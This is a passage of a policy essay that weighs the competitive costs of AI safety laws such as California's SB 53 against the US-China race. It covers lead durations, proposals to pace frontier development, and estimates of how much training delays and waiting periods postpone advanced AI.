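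Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese rival, and a rule slows all the developer's work by 2.5%. It would lose about nine days of its lead each year. At 10%, it would lose about five weeks a year, and the lead would disappear after five years. A reporting law would decide who is ahead only if it caused much more friction than Alexander estimates.

Krishnan also wonders whether compliance would put off the brilliant young researchers AI companies want to hire. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice once candidates told them so. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise a practice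 because they think it will help them get the job.

Alexander's low estimate applies only to rules on the companies that train the largest models. He is much more worried about laws like Colorado's 2024 AI act, which required yearly assessments from the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. These organisations can't easily absorb the cost. He thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster, so slow adoption in America could help it more than a small increase in training costs would.

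He also argues that chip exports matter far more than safety laws. He cites a projection that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Legal sales of advanced chips could reduce that to about twice as much. A government worried about displacement could therefore do more by controlling chips than by repealing a reporting law.

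Safety rules might help the country that adopts them. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect their models from theft, and better protection would make them harder for foreign rivals to copy. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away, and he rejects all three claims.

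Abiri's main evidence that leads are short comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On a site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though America had about ten times as much computing power. To explain this, Abiri points to companies that publish their models, researchers who change jobs, and methods that make training cheaper.

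These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up, because a gap has to shrink when both countries' models approach a perfect score. They are also nearly two years old. In December 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest public American models. American companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the real gap may be wider.

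If rivals catch up within months anyway, a company that abandons safety rules gains only a temporary advantage. But a small lead is also easier to lose, and a three-month delay matters more to a country that is six months ahead than to one that is three years ahead. Short leads are therefore a good reason to reject permanent deregulation, but they don't show that a country can delay for long without losing its lead.

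Abiri's evidence that oversight places little burden on companies is mixed. Britain's regulatory sandbox for financial firms cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But those firms may have been better than their peers to begin with. The typical time the FDA took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period. This shows that a regulator can become faster, but review still delays new drugs. Abiri also cites a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. For reporting laws like SB 53, Alexander's estimate is better evidence of a low cost than these comparisons are.

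On security, Abiri argues that dangerous abilities spread as quickly as useful ones. If an American company rushes out a model that can help someone design a biological weapon, criminals and hostile governments will soon have a similar model. He expects deregulation to increase cyberattacks and disinformation first, then the danger from biological weapons, and eventually the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. This argument is persuasive when the leading developers are the source of the danger, but less so if a developer abroad would release an equally dangerous model a few months later, since American rules would then only postpone the harm.

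### Whether it matters who is first

Who developed a technology first has usually mattered little. Alexander's earlier essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison arguably won that race and became rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is similar, a safety rule that helps a foreign rival costs some American companies money without making the world much more dangerous.

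Being first could matter far more if an AI system can improve its successors, because a lead of a few months might then grow until nobody can catch up. Krishnan thinks the race argument depends heavily on this. He writes that losing the race would leave America in Europe's position if AI remains an ordinary technology, but that "losing is forever" if AI becomes something like a god.

Yet if an AI system could be powerful enough to make losing the race so harmful, a developer from any country that can't control it may cause a disaster. Some people want America to be first because they expect its companies to be careful, and others because they don't want an authoritarian government to control the technology. The second reason would still apply if the Chinese developer took better precautions than the American one, but it assumes that the winner could control what it had built.

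If several developers reach the same ability within months of each other, the public is exposed to the risks from all of them. Safety then depends more on how careful the least careful developer is than on which developer gets there first, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link model, where the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone.

### Testing for the wrong dangers

A rule may also make careful developers worse at safety by requiring their staff to do the wrong work. Krishnan doubts that lawmakers know which tests are useful, and says the proposals assume "a very particular threat surface", meaning a fixed idea of where the danger will come from.

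Suppose a law makes a careful developer move 20 of its 100 safety staff from their own projects to tests that are half as useful. The developer loses the equivalent of ten people's safety work. If the law also makes a careless developer with no safety staff hire 20 people to run the tests, the public gains the equivalent of ten. The law is probably still worthwhile, because the first ten people at a company that did nothing are likely to prevent more harm than the last ten at a company that employed 100.

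The attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53's definition of a serious incident, supports Krishnan's worry. But the law lets each company choose its own tests, so it can't divert much effort to the wrong ones. Detailed rules are more likely to misdirect work, especially if officials can't update them.

### Whether weak rules prevent stronger ones

People who want strict AI laws sometimes worry that a weak one will exhaust public support for regulation. Legislators can say they have dealt with the problem and move on. Suppose a weak law prevents $100 million of harm a year, and a strong one would prevent a further $1 billion. The weak law does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than ten percentage points.

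Krishnan expects the reverse. He thinks regulation works like a ratchet, and cites the growth of financial rules after 2008 and aviation rules after the attacks of September 2001. American AI laws have so far followed this pattern, as Illinois imposed duties similar to California's and added audits. That sequence shows little sign of fatigue, though it covers barely a year.

Alexander suggests another way modest rules could prevent strict ones. Governments tend to overreact after a disaster, so a rule that prevents a small disaster may also prevent the overreaction. He counts this as a benefit to the industry. Someone who thinks only strict rules will work might see it as a drawback, but they would have to hope for a disaster to get those rules.

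A weak federal law that overrode state laws would stop a state such as Illinois from passing a stronger one, even if its voters wanted it. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees for the most capable models.

### The dispute over pacing

In 2026 the debate moved from laws that require reporting to deliberately slowing AI development, which supporters call pacing. In July, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unless others do. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom".

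VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers of the most capable models would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

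The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that its fixed costs would be affordable for a large company with one family of models but not for the many businesses making small custom models. Fixed costs do hurt small firms most, and Leland's warning about industries that set their own standards also applies here.

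How far the charge fits Amodei's plan depends on whom the law would cover. His proposals are for frontier developers, and if a law used the $500 million threshold in SB 53, a startup with a small custom model would have no new duties. The speed limit would also restrict the leaders most, because they would have to keep the most capable models out of their own research. But a threshold leaves room for displacement to developers below it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and change. Exempting small developers would address Sacks's objection but do less to prevent displacement than covering them would.

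Sacks had offered an alternative in September. He told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and wanted them kept in check by product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Liability has the advantage of applying to developers of any size, but small ones are the most likely to be unable to pay damages.

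### What one company's delay changes

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of the delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting periods do more:

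| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and reports similar results. The paper explains that research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are uncertain, because they come from a simulation of progress that hasn't happened yet. They also depend on companies applying the wait throughout a period of very rapid progress.

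The six-week delay changes so little mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. A law that made every company pause training in the same way but let their other research continue might not achieve much more. So making a rule compulsory isn't enough if it restricts the wrong activity.

Competitors would limit what a delay could achieve, even if it stopped all of a company's work. Suppose one American company would develop a dangerous ability in 12 months, a second in 13 months and a Chinese company in 18 months. The table shows the effect of a one-year delay.

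| Who delays for a year | Who develops the ability first | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | The second American company, in month 13 | 1 month |
| Both American companies | The Chinese company, in month 18 | 6 months |
| All three | The leading American company, in month 24 | 12 months |

A delay can't gain more time than the participants' lead over the nearest developer that doesn't take part. A developer that delays voluntarily gains very little if its competitors are close behind, and it also loses its lead. This is the strongest reason for a law, and Amodei says that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies. A voluntary delay can still show that a precaution is practical or persuade others to copy it, as he hopes the 14-day wait will. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses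 that wait as far too small, comparing it to a driver near a cliff in fog slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

The same limit applies to countries. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all office work by up to five months, which could use up most of an American lead of six months. The race argument is therefore much stronger against pacing than against SB 53, which probably delays a developer by days. Amodei thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead. He opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

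Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. If he is right about the time needed, even a law that bound every American company would not cover all the developers that matter, because it would leave out China's.

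Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats could push an AI bill through Congress after they take control in January, though the White House may resist it. An agreement with China is much further off. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't require either country to slow down.
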